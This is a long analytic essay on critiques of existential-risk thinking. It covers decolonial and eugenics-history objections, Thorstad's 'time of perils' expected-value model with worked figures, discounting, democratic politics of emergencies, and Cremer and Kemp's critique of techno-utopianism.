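If biopolitics is about populations, existential risk reduction may need its own name. Davidson (2022) proposes the term in his title, *Extinctiopolitics*, for the politics he finds in the work of Bostrom and Ord. This politics aims to optimise humanity's future life by predicting and preventing whatever might annihilate it.

Reducing existential risk differs from the way a health ministry manages a population. Suppose 30 of every thousand infants die one year. Officials can introduce a vaccine, count again and see whether the figure has fallen to 25. They expect some deaths, and a single death doesn't mean the policy has failed. Extinction has no annual rate that officials can watch fall, and one occurrence would be total failure. A policy to prevent it could succeed completely without visibly improving anyone's life.

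Davidson argues that this politics also has an ideological function, which he explains with Freud's idea of a screen memory, a vivid memory of something harmless that stands in for a related but more disturbing one. He thinks the image of the whole species dying works in a similar way, reminding people of disasters that are already happening, above all the climate crisis, while obscuring the social conditions behind them. In his view, people both acknowledge and repress present-day capitalism's tendency to destroy the living world through this image. For instance, a film about an asteroid can make an audience dread a ruined planet without making them think about the companies that sell oil.

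Some of the evidence fits Davidson's claim. Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity might suddenly end put runaway global warming last, and he meant the kind that may have made Venus uninhabitable. But researchers who came to the field from environmental science have written at length about soil, water and climate. The claim is hard to test against either fact, because ignoring the climate can count as repressing it and discussing it can count as acknowledging it. It is easier to check whether an account of a danger names the businesses and governments that cause it. Many accounts do badly on that test, including any that describe warming simply as something "humanity" has done.

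### Whose world ends?

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask whose world people mean when they warn that the world is about to end. They examine popular and influential writing on human extinction, global catastrophic risk and ecological collapse, and argue that its real concern is "securing white futures". As an alternative, they turn to visions of the future by Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour.

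For some peoples, the end of the world has already happened. In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods quote the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who says that Indigenous peoples have already endured the hardships that many others dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation. In *The Apocalypse from Below*, Davidson (2024) cites the Indigenous theorist Nick Estes, who calls Indigenous people "post-apocalyptic", and the novelist N. K. Jemisin, who describes Black history as "the apocalypse again and again and again".

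A people can lose its land, its government and much of its language and still have descendants who rebuild, whereas extinction would leave no descendants. The comparison therefore doesn't establish a precedent for extinction, but it does suggest that researchers studying how communities survive a collapse have overlooked people who know a good deal about it. Bostrom has complained that scholars neglect human extinction. When Schuster and Woods searched an academic database in March 2020, they found about 100 papers on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. They object that existential risk researchers have hardly used the research on genocide or the responses of Indigenous peoples to it.

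Davidson thinks it matters politically who predicts the end of the world. When oppressed people do so, they may be describing their position accurately, because a society built on their oppression can't include them as equals without changing completely. Enslaved people on plantations, for example, had no reform they could vote for. Powerful people who use the same language hide the choices they still have. Davidson's examples range from European colonisers, who claimed they had to dispossess Indigenous peoples, to technology billionaires who present bunkers and space colonies as the only way to survive dangers such as nuclear war and misaligned AI.

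This is a good reason to look for choices that a warning leaves out. For example, when AI companies say that competition prevents them from slowing down alone, their own decisions help maintain that constraint. But the AI workers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 are also powerful by Davidson's standard, and they asked governments for an option that did not yet exist. A speaker's position also doesn't settle whether a warning is accurate. Davidson asks when apocalyptic language is politically defensible, so his test can't replace an estimate of the danger.

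The economist Robin Hanson, one of the people Mitchell and Chaudhury criticise, has also replied to their charge about white futures. In a 2008 book chapter, he considered how a hundred survivors might rebuild after a catastrophe. They could not run a modern economy and might have to start by hunting and gathering, so he suggested stocking a refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers" who would have to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully" until it was safe to leave. In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson says Mitchell and Chaudhury claimed that he was quite literally suggesting imprisoning and enslaving people of colour so that whiteness could regenerate. He answers that he meant to hire volunteers and did not much care about anyone's race, and he asks how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

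Hanson seems right about the passage. It describes the self-control the residents would need, and nothing in it implies force. But in the plan, hunting and gathering is the first stage on the way back to industry, and the people who practise it matter because they have skills that others lack. Their descendants might prefer to keep hunting. Whether that would count as a recovery or as the permanent loss of humanity's potential depends on which future one thinks humanity should have.

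### An older fear of extinction

Some of the first people to plan against human extinction wanted to protect a much narrower group than all of humanity. *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021) traces this history in Britain after Charles Darwin. Darwin had shown that species die out through ordinary changes over long periods, which made extinction look like something people could foresee and prevent. His cousin Francis Galton then started the eugenics movement, which sought to improve human heredity by influencing who had children.

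Many British eugenicists feared that the poor would outbreed the people on whom civilisation supposedly depended. In a book published in 1923, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which growing embryos outside the womb had narrowly saved civilisation from collapse due to the greater fertility of "the less desirable members of the population". Charles Bond, a doctor, compared the poor to cancer cells in a 1928 lecture. He speculated that higher fertility among the elite might decide whether the race survived, and said people should welcome the extinction of those he called degenerate. In 1936 the biologist Julian Huxley warned that humanity would gradually destroy itself if eugenics was not widely adopted.

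Bond had already decided which people the species needed, so he could call for one group's extinction while claiming to protect the species. Other eugenicists had more generous politics. Haldane opposed imperialism, and Huxley spoke out against the Nazi programme. Harper mentions this partly to warn that good intentions did not keep them from seeing poor people's children as a threat.

He criticizes today's researchers for not having faced this history. The book he is reviewing, Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020), discusses several writers from that history at length without using the word "eugenics". He does not accuse the researchers of a hidden plot, and he considers it hyperbolic to say that Bostrom's philosophy contains the ingredients of genocide.

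The eugenicists are only one source of the modern field. The physicists who warned about hydrogen bombs in the 1950s were afraid of weapons, and their argument did not depend on who had children. An idea's origin also doesn't show that it is false. But Bostrom's 2002 paper listed "dysgenic pressures" as an existential risk, meaning the possibility that people with less intellectual talent would have more children and the species would slowly become less intelligent. He thought other developments would make this irrelevant long before it had much effect. Still, this is the eugenicists' fear that the wrong people will have children, and it shows that a list of threats to humanity can include a judgement about which humans are valuable.

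### Scale and importance

Under Bostrom's classification, genocide is a local risk, and his own example was the annihilation of several Native American nations. Schuster and Woods object that this comes close to rationalising the suffering of oppressed peoples. They also criticise a graph in his 2013 paper that shows world population since 1900, and his observation in the caption that the world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register".

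The caption describes the curve correctly. The Nazis murdered about six million Jews, about a quarter of one per cent of a world population of roughly 2.3 billion. But those six million were about two-thirds of the Jews of Europe, and anyone who looks only at the total will not see that a people was nearly destroyed.

Bostrom could reply that classifying harms by scale does not rank their moral importance. When doctors call a disease a pandemic because it has spread across the world, they don't imply that an outbreak that kills everyone in one village matters less to the villagers. Bostrom called such events tragic, and his classification needs a term for harms that do not affect everyone.

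This is enough to defend the classification, but not everything people do with it. Once someone uses expected value to set priorities, the scale of a harm largely determines its rank. Suppose that 10¹⁴ people are still to be born, the most cautious figure Greaves and MacAskill use, and that each of their lives adds to the value of the future. Preventing with certainty a genocide of a million people then has the same expected value as lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million, since 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶. On this reasoning, a donor who could instead reduce the risk by twice as much should do so and let the genocide happen. People can avoid this result by rejecting the total view, but not just by saying that the categories are neutral.

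Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide threatens the whole species under Bostrom's own definition, because its perpetrators want to change humanity permanently by removing some ways of being human. Their argument holds for a regime that achieves this aim. If the Nazis had conquered the world and ruled it forever, Bostrom could have called that an existential catastrophe. But it doesn't follow that every genocide is one, since other people may defeat the perpetrators.

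A better argument for taking the loss of a people seriously extends Frick's view that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. A people with its own language, stories and way of life seems worth preserving for the same reason. If the last speakers of a language die, higher birth rates elsewhere can restore the size of the population but not what those speakers knew. Anyone who accepts Frick's reason for preserving humanity should therefore regard genocide as the same kind of loss on a smaller scale. They could still give preventing extinction a higher priority, but they could not treat the destruction of a people as merely a temporary fall in population.

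### Saving people and saving the species

Another reply to the critics is that extinction would kill the worst-off along with everyone else. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe could end humanity only by eliminating virtually everyone, in every environment where people live. Most of the dead would be in Asia and Africa, where most people live. Smaller catastrophes would often hit poor people hardest. If a volcanic eruption ruined several harvests, for example, rich countries could outbid poor ones for the remaining grain. It is therefore hard to argue that preventing such disasters serves only white people, whatever the motives of those who write about them.

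The reply works less well for existential catastrophes that leave survivors. A permanent dictatorship might treat its favoured subjects well and enslave the rest, so the harm could be as unequal as under any earlier tyranny. The reply also concerns only the harm being prevented, and the means of preventing it can affect people unequally too.

Two measures against an engineered pandemic show the difference. Governments could monitor wastewater for new pathogens and share the results, which would help protect everyone an outbreak might reach. Or they could build a refuge for a hundred people, as in Hanson's example. If the disease then killed everyone outside, the refuge would prevent extinction by saving one person in 80 million. Both measures protect humanity if the word means the species, but only monitoring does much for the people alive now.

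Someone who cares mainly about the distant future might reasonably want the refuge too, since the survivors could rebuild. But the other eight billion people have little reason to see it as protection, particularly if they pay for it and have no say in who gets a place. Any proposal to safeguard humanity should therefore state how many living people it would save if it worked, and who they would be.

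### A shared danger with unequal responsibility

Critics who distrust the word "humanity" face a further difficulty. If a few people can kill everyone, everyone has an interest in stopping them, and that interest is hard to express without some word for all of them. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, whom Zimmer compares with Foucault, wrote in the 1950s that humanity had once been only an idea and was now "an inescapable fact". Before nuclear weapons, a political community could fail without endangering the species, and others would be left to learn from its mistakes.

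Speaking of many worlds and futures does not solve the problem either. Chipato and Chandler, who discuss decolonial, Indigenous and Black visions of the future, warn that attempts to get beyond modernity can repeat its patterns of governance, discipline and assimilation. A movement that rejects a single future for humanity may still want other people to live by the one it prefers. These different futures also face common threats, such as an engineered virus that could end them all.

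A common danger justifies talking about humanity as a whole, at least when describing who is at risk, but it doesn't justify describing humanity as the cause. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies train the most powerful AI models. A farmer in Malawi shares the danger from both without being responsible for either. Schuster and Woods make a related point by quoting the geographer Kathryn Yusoff, who objects that the "we" in talk of a human-dominated planet silences the people it has subjugated. They add that the minerals for advanced technologies come largely from communities that others have long treated as expendable.

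Even Castle Bravo, which convinced many observers that people could now destroy humankind, did not harm everyone equally. American officials chose to explode the bomb in the Pacific, far from their own cities. Some fallout spread around the world, but the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone soon developed acute radiation sickness. Physicists who understood fallout had good reason to warn the whole world about it, but their knowledge did not entitle them, or the governments they worked for, to decide how much of the danger those fishermen should bear.

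## Is the present century really the decisive one?

In many accounts of existential risk, nuclear weapons mark the start of a dangerous period. For some 3,000 centuries before that, an asteroid might have ended the human species, but people could not have done so themselves. If humanity survives the dangerous period, these accounts hold, it will reach a safe future that could last far longer than its past. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period the "time of perils". He imagined that life on many planets discovers science, quickly gains the power to destroy itself, and then either learns to limit its use of that power or dies out.

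On this view, people alive now matter more than almost anyone before or after them, because they could lose the whole future or secure it. But the safe future is only a forecast, and if the danger never passes, much less depends on what people do this century.

### What one safer century is worth

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad works out how much less. He starts from a simple model of Ord's in which each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. In this model, every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

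Humanity has a 1 − r chance of surviving this century, a (1 − r)² chance of surviving the next one too, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth four centuries of human life if existential risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries.

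1. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r.
2. If humanity survives, it has this century, worth v, and the future after it, worth v(1 − r) ÷ r. Together these come to v ÷ r.
3. The programme is therefore worth fr × (v ÷ r), which is fv.

In this calculation, a programme that removes a tenth of the risk brings the same gain whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20 per cent, the programme raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v, where v is the value of one century. If the risk is 2 per cent, the programme adds only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again 0.1v. The gains are equal because a higher risk lets the programme remove more risk but reduces the expected length of the future in the same proportion.

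The pessimist's case gets worse if we compare cuts of the same number of percentage points, which might seem fairer because it may be harder to get from 20 per cent to 18 than from 2 to 1.8. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v when it is 2 per cent.

A tenth of a century of everyone's life is still an enormous benefit, equivalent to a billion lives if ten billion people live in a century. Any government that could achieve it should do so. The model mainly affects the case for spending on very small reductions in risk. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that $100 spent on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹². With a 20 per cent risk in every century, survival is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives, so the $100 saves an expected 0.05 lives. That is twice as many as the same money would save if spent on bednets, compared with 4,000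 times as many on their most cautious estimate of the future population.

Thorstad also tries assumptions that favour the longtermist. If people spread through space in every direction at a steady speed, the value of a century might grow with the cube of time. Removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk would then be worth about 60v, provided the expansion started now. Without growth, a programme that could remove a tenth of the risk in this century and every later one would still be worth just 0.56v. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the same model to more complicated paths of risk and to effects of different durations.

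### If the danger passes

The result changes greatly if the risk falls. Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, counting this one, and the future after it has an expected value of S. The programme is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, and it is never more than fv. Nearly all the value comes from the other part, the improved chance of reaching safety.

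If the risk drops from 20 to 0.1 per cent after this century, S is 999v, and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 20v, 200 times its value in the simple model. If the drop comes only after ten centuries, humanity must first survive nine more centuries at 20 per cent risk. The chance of that is 0.8⁹, or about 13 per cent, so the same reduction is worth about 2.8v.

| Risk per century once the danger passes | After 1 century | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 |
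|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two patients. One has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but will probably live a long life if she survives it. She should spend a great deal to get through the weekend. The other faces the same daily chance for a whole year. He will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he would do better to enjoy the time he has.

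Longtermists can reply that they don't need to be confident that the danger will pass. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this century, the programme would be worth about 20,000v, so even a 1 per cent chance of that contributes 200v. Sceptics answer that 1 per cent is far too high, because few quantities in nature rise sharply, fall almost to zero and then stay there for a million centuries. If the chance is one in a million, the same calculation gives only 0.02v.

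Humanity's past weakens this answer a little. A species would be very unlikely to last 3,000 centuries at a risk of 20 per cent per century, so if the risk is that high now, it must have risen recently, and it might change again. But the past is no evidence that the risk will fall, and still less that it will stay low, so the longtermist needs a reason to expect both.

### Wisdom, wealth and other planets

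Sagan thought the danger came from humanity becoming powerful without becoming wise. Ord develops this idea by comparing humanity to an adolescent who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this growth should happen soon or how it would lower the risk so much. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's population joined a united world, its government would answer to 20 times as many people. It might then care 20 times as much about extinction, but even if the risk fell twentyfold, it would only drop from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. More patient institutions would help too, but voters might reject a government far more patient than they are.

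A government might get more than a twentyfold fall in risk from a twentyfold increase in concern if the best safeguards are cheap and neglected. The historical record is mixed. Governments have cut the world's nuclear arsenals from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, which shows that people can reduce a danger they created, but after four decades they are still a long way from removing it.

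Wealth provides a more precise argument. Pollution often rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to want clean air more than another car. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk might follow it too. In his model

risk = δ × Cᵉ ÷ Hᵇ

where C is what people consume, H is what they produce for safety, and δ, e and b are constants. Suppose e and b are both 1. If consumption and safety both double, the risk stays the same. If people move workers into safety, so that H quadruples while C doubles, the risk halves. A society that keeps doing this can drive the risk towards zero.

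Growth might therefore make people safer, for two reasons that Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) give in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people willing to give up more for safety, because an extra dollar matters less to richer people and they have a better future to lose. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) stress that stopping growth isn't safe if a dangerous technology already exists. Nuclear warheads, for example, would still pose a risk every year if growth stopped tomorrow.

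There is some evidence that people behave this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the dramatic rise in health's share of spending and the growth of research into alternative energy. But a patient who buys a heart operation gets the benefit personally, while a country that pays to prevent extinction shares the benefit with everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Thorstad makes this point against Aschenbrenner, whose result requires societies to allocate their resources optimally.

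He also doubts that consumption is the main source of danger, since buying more goods doesn't make engineered viruses more likely. That danger grows with biological knowledge, and some of the research that would make people safer would also add to the danger. Ord, for instance, opposes developing the means to deflect asteroids, because someone could use the same technology to steer one towards the Earth. Society might also start spending on safety too late. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a case in which people hand control to an advanced AI, with its values fixed, before anyone has realised that growth is raising the risk. The AI might then underestimate the danger and never start spending on safety.

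Some people hope that settling other planets will end the time of perils. If ten planets each faced an independent 20 per cent risk per century, the chance of losing all of them in the same century would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Independence is plausible for asteroids and volcanoes, but natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total. A hostile AI that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars, and so could a virus carried by a spacecraft. Distance would be a better defence if people lived around many stars, because even light would take years to travel between them. But settlement on that scale is many thousands of years away, which is too late to make the time of perils short.

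### Would safe AI end it?

Bostrom has suggested that advanced AI could put civilisation under the control of a single authority able to manage every other danger. Thorstad sets this argument aside as too complicated for one paper, so his doubts about wisdom, wealth and space don't apply to it. Bostrom's argument is probably the best reason for thinking the danger could end soon, since such AI might arrive within decades.

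Whether the danger from AI itself would pass depends on what kind of danger it is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) distinguishes "step risk" from "state risk". Step risk arises once with each gain in capability, such as when a developer switches on a system cleverer than any before it. Going slowly reduces this risk only if people use the time to learn something. State risk builds up for as long as people live with AI at a given level, as when criminals could misuse the same model in any year. If AI is mainly a step risk and its capabilities eventually level off, humanity could get past the danger, whereas if it is mainly a state risk, the danger continues until someone finds a remedy.

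The same paper treats safety research as a stock of knowledge that lowers all later risk. Ten discoveries that each halved the risk would bring it from 20 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. This would be a route to existential security, but the halving is an assumption of the model. A future AI might also make old safety methods useless.

Surviving the arrival of AI would not by itself produce the enormous values in the bottom row of the table. Ord puts the total risk for this century at one in six, including one in ten from AI. If the AI risk vanished after this century and the other risks stayed the same, the total would still be about 7.4 per cent per century, and removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth only about 0.23v. To reach those enormous values, AI would also have to protect people from engineered viruses and nuclear war for thousands of centuries.

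### Counting later benefits for less

Economists discount future benefits, meaning they count them for less, partly because nobody may be alive to enjoy them.

Economic growth is the least controversial reason for discounting future benefits. If people a century from now are seven times as rich, an extra $7 may do them no more good than $1 does someone today. This argument applies to money, but there is no obvious reason to extend it to lives, since a rich person's death is no less bad than a poor person's.

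Under pure time preference, by contrast, a benefit counts for less simply because it comes later. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, one life now is worth about 145 lives in 500 years, since 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145. By the same rule, someone in 1526 who could save one neighbour by causing 144 deaths in 2026 should have done so. Most philosophers think this is as arbitrary as counting people for less because they live far away.

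Economists often infer how impatient people are from how they save and borrow, and many think a democratic government should respect that impatience. They also worry that with no time preference, each generation might have to live in poverty so that its many successors could be richer. A philosopher can answer that someone's impatience to spend their own savings doesn't show that another person's pain matters less. But the worry about sacrifice is serious, and a few philosophers now defend giving extra weight to nearer generations. Economists are divided too. *Just Out of Our Reach* (Andersson, 2024) mentions a further criticism by the sociologist Liliana Doganova, that calculations that discount the future let people keep passing the burden of climate change to later generations.

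Discounting future benefits for the chance of extinction doesn't require a view on pure time preference, which values benefits less simply because they come later. It multiplies a benefit that depends on people being alive by the probability that they will be. If the risk is a constant 20 per cent per century, the chance that anyone is alive in 500 years is 33 per cent, so one life now is worth about three then. Thorstad points out that critics of longtermism could rely on this discount instead of pure time preference, provided they accept a high estimate of the risk.

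The size of this discount depends on whether the time of perils ends. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, humanity's chance of surviving 100 centuries is about one in five billion. If the risk falls to 0.1 per cent after the first century, that chance is 72 per cent.

People also know less about what their acts will lead to as they look further ahead. In *Dreaming in millennia*, Wenzlhuemer uses work by the philosophers Amanda Askell and Sven Neth to argue that in a complex system, present conditions matter less and less to what happens much later. He compares longtermists to Hari Seldon, the hero of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, who steers a galactic civilisation for a thousand years using equations that work only in fiction. This objection is strong against designing institutions for the year 12000 but weaker against preventing extinction, because it is easy to predict that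 an extinct humanity will have no descendants. But the time of perils is itself a prediction about thousands of centuries, and without it, preventing extinction this century is much less valuable.

### A clock for 10,000 years

In 1995 the computer scientist Danny Hillis imagined a clock that would tick once a year and run for 10,000 years. Builders are now installing one in a shaft cut into rock on Jeff Bezos's ranch in Texas, and it has cost at least $42 million so far. Bezos calls it a symbol of long-term thinking.

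In *Between Two Clocks*, Díaz Alva (2026) treats the clock as a symbol of what is wrong with longtermism's idea of time, because clocks divide time into equal, empty units. Drawing on Marxist historians, he argues that this way of experiencing time became dominant with industrial capitalism, which needed it to measure working hours and coordinate trade. In his view, longtermists treat it as the only kind of time and extend it as far as they can imagine. He thinks this leads to "blank futurism", a term he takes from the historian Gary Wilder. The future becomes more of the present, with further technical progress and accumulation of wealth, and people have only to protect it from risks. This leaves out the possibility that they might live under a quite different social order.

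The simple model fits this description closely, because it gives every century the same value whether people live in freedom or slavery. But Thorstad uses the model to criticise longtermists, who reject it because they think one century differs from all the others. Anyone can also replace v, the model's fixed value for each century, with a value that depends on how people live. Díaz Alva accepts that using equal units of time doesn't commit a person to capitalism either.

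He is more convincing about what risk management leaves out. An official whose job is to keep the chance of catastrophe below some figure has no professional reason to ask whether people would like to live differently. If most public discussion of the future took that form, people would have less opportunity to ask that question.

### Emergencies and elections

The political theorist Jonathan White thinks policy targets have already turned the future into something for experts to manage. In *The Future as a Democratic Resource*, he observes that governments have plenty of policies for the future, such as inflation targets and goals for cutting carbon emissions by 2050, but hardly any politics of it. Nineteenth-century socialists and liberals, by contrast, offered a picture of a different society, which gave strangers a reason to organise together and keep going after a defeat.

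Democracy also needs a future in which people can correct their mistakes. White argues in *In the Long Run* (2024) that the losers of an election accept the result because they expect another chance to win. A party that loses a vote on taxes can wait five years and try again. But if its supporters believe that the winners will let the planet burn in the meantime, or that the country will soon cease to exist, they see no reason to wait. White links this sense of finality to the storming of the US Capitol in 2021 and of Brazil's presidential palace in 2023.

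Existential risk reduction may be especially prone to this problem. People who expect a catastrophe soon have a reason to cut debate short, and the size of the future at stake makes almost any delay look reckless. A false belief that time is running out can also be dangerous. White cites historians who found this belief among European statesmen on the verge of war in the early twentieth century. The statesmen thought their position was weakening and that any delay would be punished, so war seemed better sooner than later.

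White has little interest in longtermism and considers its largest timescales too remote to have much to do with democratic politics. He dismisses them too quickly, because it is up to living voters whether to build a dangerous technology, even if some of the reasons for caution concern people a million years away. His explanation of recent politics is also hard to test. *Politics of the Future in an Age of Emergencies* (Polivtseva and White, 2026) discusses support for Donald Trump as partly a rebellion against leaders who reduce the future to numbers, but people had many other reasons to vote for him.

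### Some windows do close

Andersson, a historian of ideas, objects that White treats very different emergencies alike. A nationalist who says the country is about to vanish and a scientist who measures ocean warming both say time is short, but only the scientist has measurements to support the claim. Problems often become emergencies because people put off dealing with them, sometimes by democratic vote. White proposes rebuilding political parties, and Andersson asks whether there is time for that.

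Physics alone can set a deadline for preventing a catastrophe. Suppose a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second. If it does so 20 years before impact, the asteroid moves about 6,300 kilometres from its original path, roughly the radius of the Earth. If it does so one year before impact, the asteroid moves only about 300 kilometres. A parliament that spent those 19 years debating would lose the option of deflecting the asteroid with such a small push, however good the debate was.

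Other deadlines exist because of what people are doing. If a company says it must release a model this month because a rival will release one next month, the two companies have created the deadline, and a government could remove it by making both wait. The AI workers who asked in July 2026 for a way to slow research wanted to push back a deadline of this kind. Their warning was urgent, but they wanted to give people more time to decide. So for any deadline, it helps to ask who set it and what exactly will become impossible once it has passed.

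The length of the time of perils also matters. If the danger will be over in a few decades, a single great effort might be enough, and people might tolerate a good deal of haste. If it will last ten centuries, with a 20 per cent risk in each, humanity has about an 11 per cent chance of surviving it, and one generation can do little to improve that. Safety would depend on institutions that dozens of generations keep funding and repairing. People are unlikely to keep supporting an institution that their grandparents set up in a panic and that they cannot change.

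## What future is being protected, and who decides that it is good?

If a virus killed everyone, humanity would clearly have lost its future, whatever one's theory of the good life. But an existential catastrophe can also be a permanent and drastic loss of potential, which is harder to recognise because it depends on some idea of what humanity could have become and which of those possibilities were worth having. If governments banned AI research forever, for example, some people would say that humanity had saved itself, and others that it had thrown away most of what it might have achieved.

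### Potential for what?

Bostrom's standard for a good future is technological maturity, meaning near-complete control over nature, put to good use. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp quote his view that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe. They criticise the field from inside, having worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that did much to establish it.

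They object that this standard puts a future in which nuclear war soon kills everyone in the same category as one in which people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's figures show why he would group them together, though he doesn't have to say they are equally bad. With 10¹⁶ lives on Earth against a possible 10⁵² among the stars, the Earthbound future would contain one part in 10³⁶ of the possible lives, which by this measure is hardly better than nothing. Someone who doesn't think value grows with the number of lives has no reason to compare futures this way.

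One can defend technological maturity as a neutral goal because it adds choices. A civilisation that can cure every disease can still choose to live simply, whereas one without medicine can't choose to cure anybody. But new abilities can also take choices away. If some parents could greatly increase their children's intelligence, others might have to do the same or watch their children fall behind. Cremer and Kemp worry that such enhancements could create a biological caste system, with an enhanced elite ruling everyone else.

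### Can the question wait?

Ord tries to avoid committing humanity to any particular goal. As Cremer and Kemp describe his proposal, humanity's potential is the whole set of futures open to it, and people should reach existential security before they begin a "long reflection", a patient discussion among all of humanity about which future to pursue.

This makes a good deal of sense. Someone who inherits a house and hasn't decided what to do with it still has a reason to put out a fire in the kitchen. An asteroid strike would rule out nearly every future that anyone wants, so people can agree to prevent it without agreeing about anything else.

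The question of which futures are good is harder to postpone when the danger is a bad society instead of a fire. Existential security is supposed to include safety from permanent dystopias, so nobody can tell whether they have reached it without knowing which societies count as dystopias. Ord already counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. He also warns of "desired dystopias", in which ideology or manipulation has so corrupted people's choices that they might, for example, give up all further technological progress. He could say that the problem is the corruption, not the decision. But if the long reflection ended in a vote to stop inventing things, somebody would have to judge whether the voters had thought carefully or had been misled, and a person who regards stopping as a disaster will be inclined to say they were misled.

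How humanity achieves security also affects which futures remain possible. Suppose governments can make the world safe from engineered viruses and hostile AI in either of two ways. They could permanently stop AI development at its present level, which would make a posthuman future very unlikely. Or they could let a company build a superintelligent AI to guard against every other danger, which would give enormous influence to whoever wrote its instructions. Either way, before the long reflection began, someone would have made one of the largest decisions it was meant to consider.

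Ord says that giving up technological development would ensure humanity's destruction by natural risks. Cremer and Kemp have seen no convincing analysis that existing technology couldn't protect people from those risks, and they ask why humanity couldn't develop defences against asteroids without also developing everything else. Ord's own estimate of natural risk, one in 10,000 per century, makes the danger look less pressing than his wording suggests, because at that rate humanity would last about a million years on average. He is right that nature would almost certainly destroy an undefended species within a billion years, but people who stopped now would have a very long time to reconsider.

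It seems possible to postpone part of the question of which future is good. People can prevent extinction without choosing among the futures that would follow, and when they do have to choose, they can prefer measures that a later generation could reverse. But they can't put off discussing their values until they have made the world permanently safe.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp think that definitions like Ord's hide the values behind them, and that Bostrom's open commitment to technological maturity is at least easier to dispute. They call the ideas they find in both writers the "techno-utopian approach", which rests on three pillars. Transhumanism describes the lives worth aiming for, such as those of digital minds far happier than people are today. Total utilitarianism holds that a universe with more of these lives is better, and strong longtermism holds that protecting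 that future is an overwhelming priority now.

The approach is an "ideal type", a simplified model that real examples fit to different degrees. Cremer and Kemp say that the most widely read books and papers in the field contain many elements of the approach, though few contain them all. This makes their criticism hard to apply to any one person. Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending, for instance, uses none of the pillars, because saving people who are already alive is enough to justify the programme's cost.

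Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold these views. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90 per cent of the 760 who replied were men, and their median age was in the early thirties. That survey covered only members, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody had asked the general public whether they accepted transhumanist ideas. They also accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they argue that when people are this unsure about morality, it is risky to let a small group with unusual values guide decisions that affect everyone.

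Their remedy begins with separating four kinds of research that the usual definitions run together:

1. Extinction ethics asks whether and why human extinction would be bad.
2. Existential ethics compares different kinds of society, and asks what humanity's potential is.
3. Research on catastrophic risks asks what could cause a global catastrophe and how likely it is.
4. Research on extinction risks asks what could kill everyone, including how a smaller catastrophe might lead to it.

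If researchers estimated the risk of extinction separately from other existential risks, an epidemiologist could estimate the chance that a virus would kill everyone without taking a view on whether people should become digital minds. Separate estimates would also prevent a common misunderstanding. Ord's one in six is his estimate for all existential catastrophes, including those that leave survivors, but newspapers have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction.

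The separation can't remove values from decisions about what to do. A government that knows the exact probability of extinction still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. Cremer and Kemp accept this, and use Ord's treatment of AI to show how values may influence advice that looks technical. Ord considers AI the greatest danger of the century, yet *The Precipice* recommends research into making it safe instead of delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp point out that existential risk researchers are often willing to restrict dangerous work in biology. They suspect the two are treated differently because AI is central to the techno-utopian future, while experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not.

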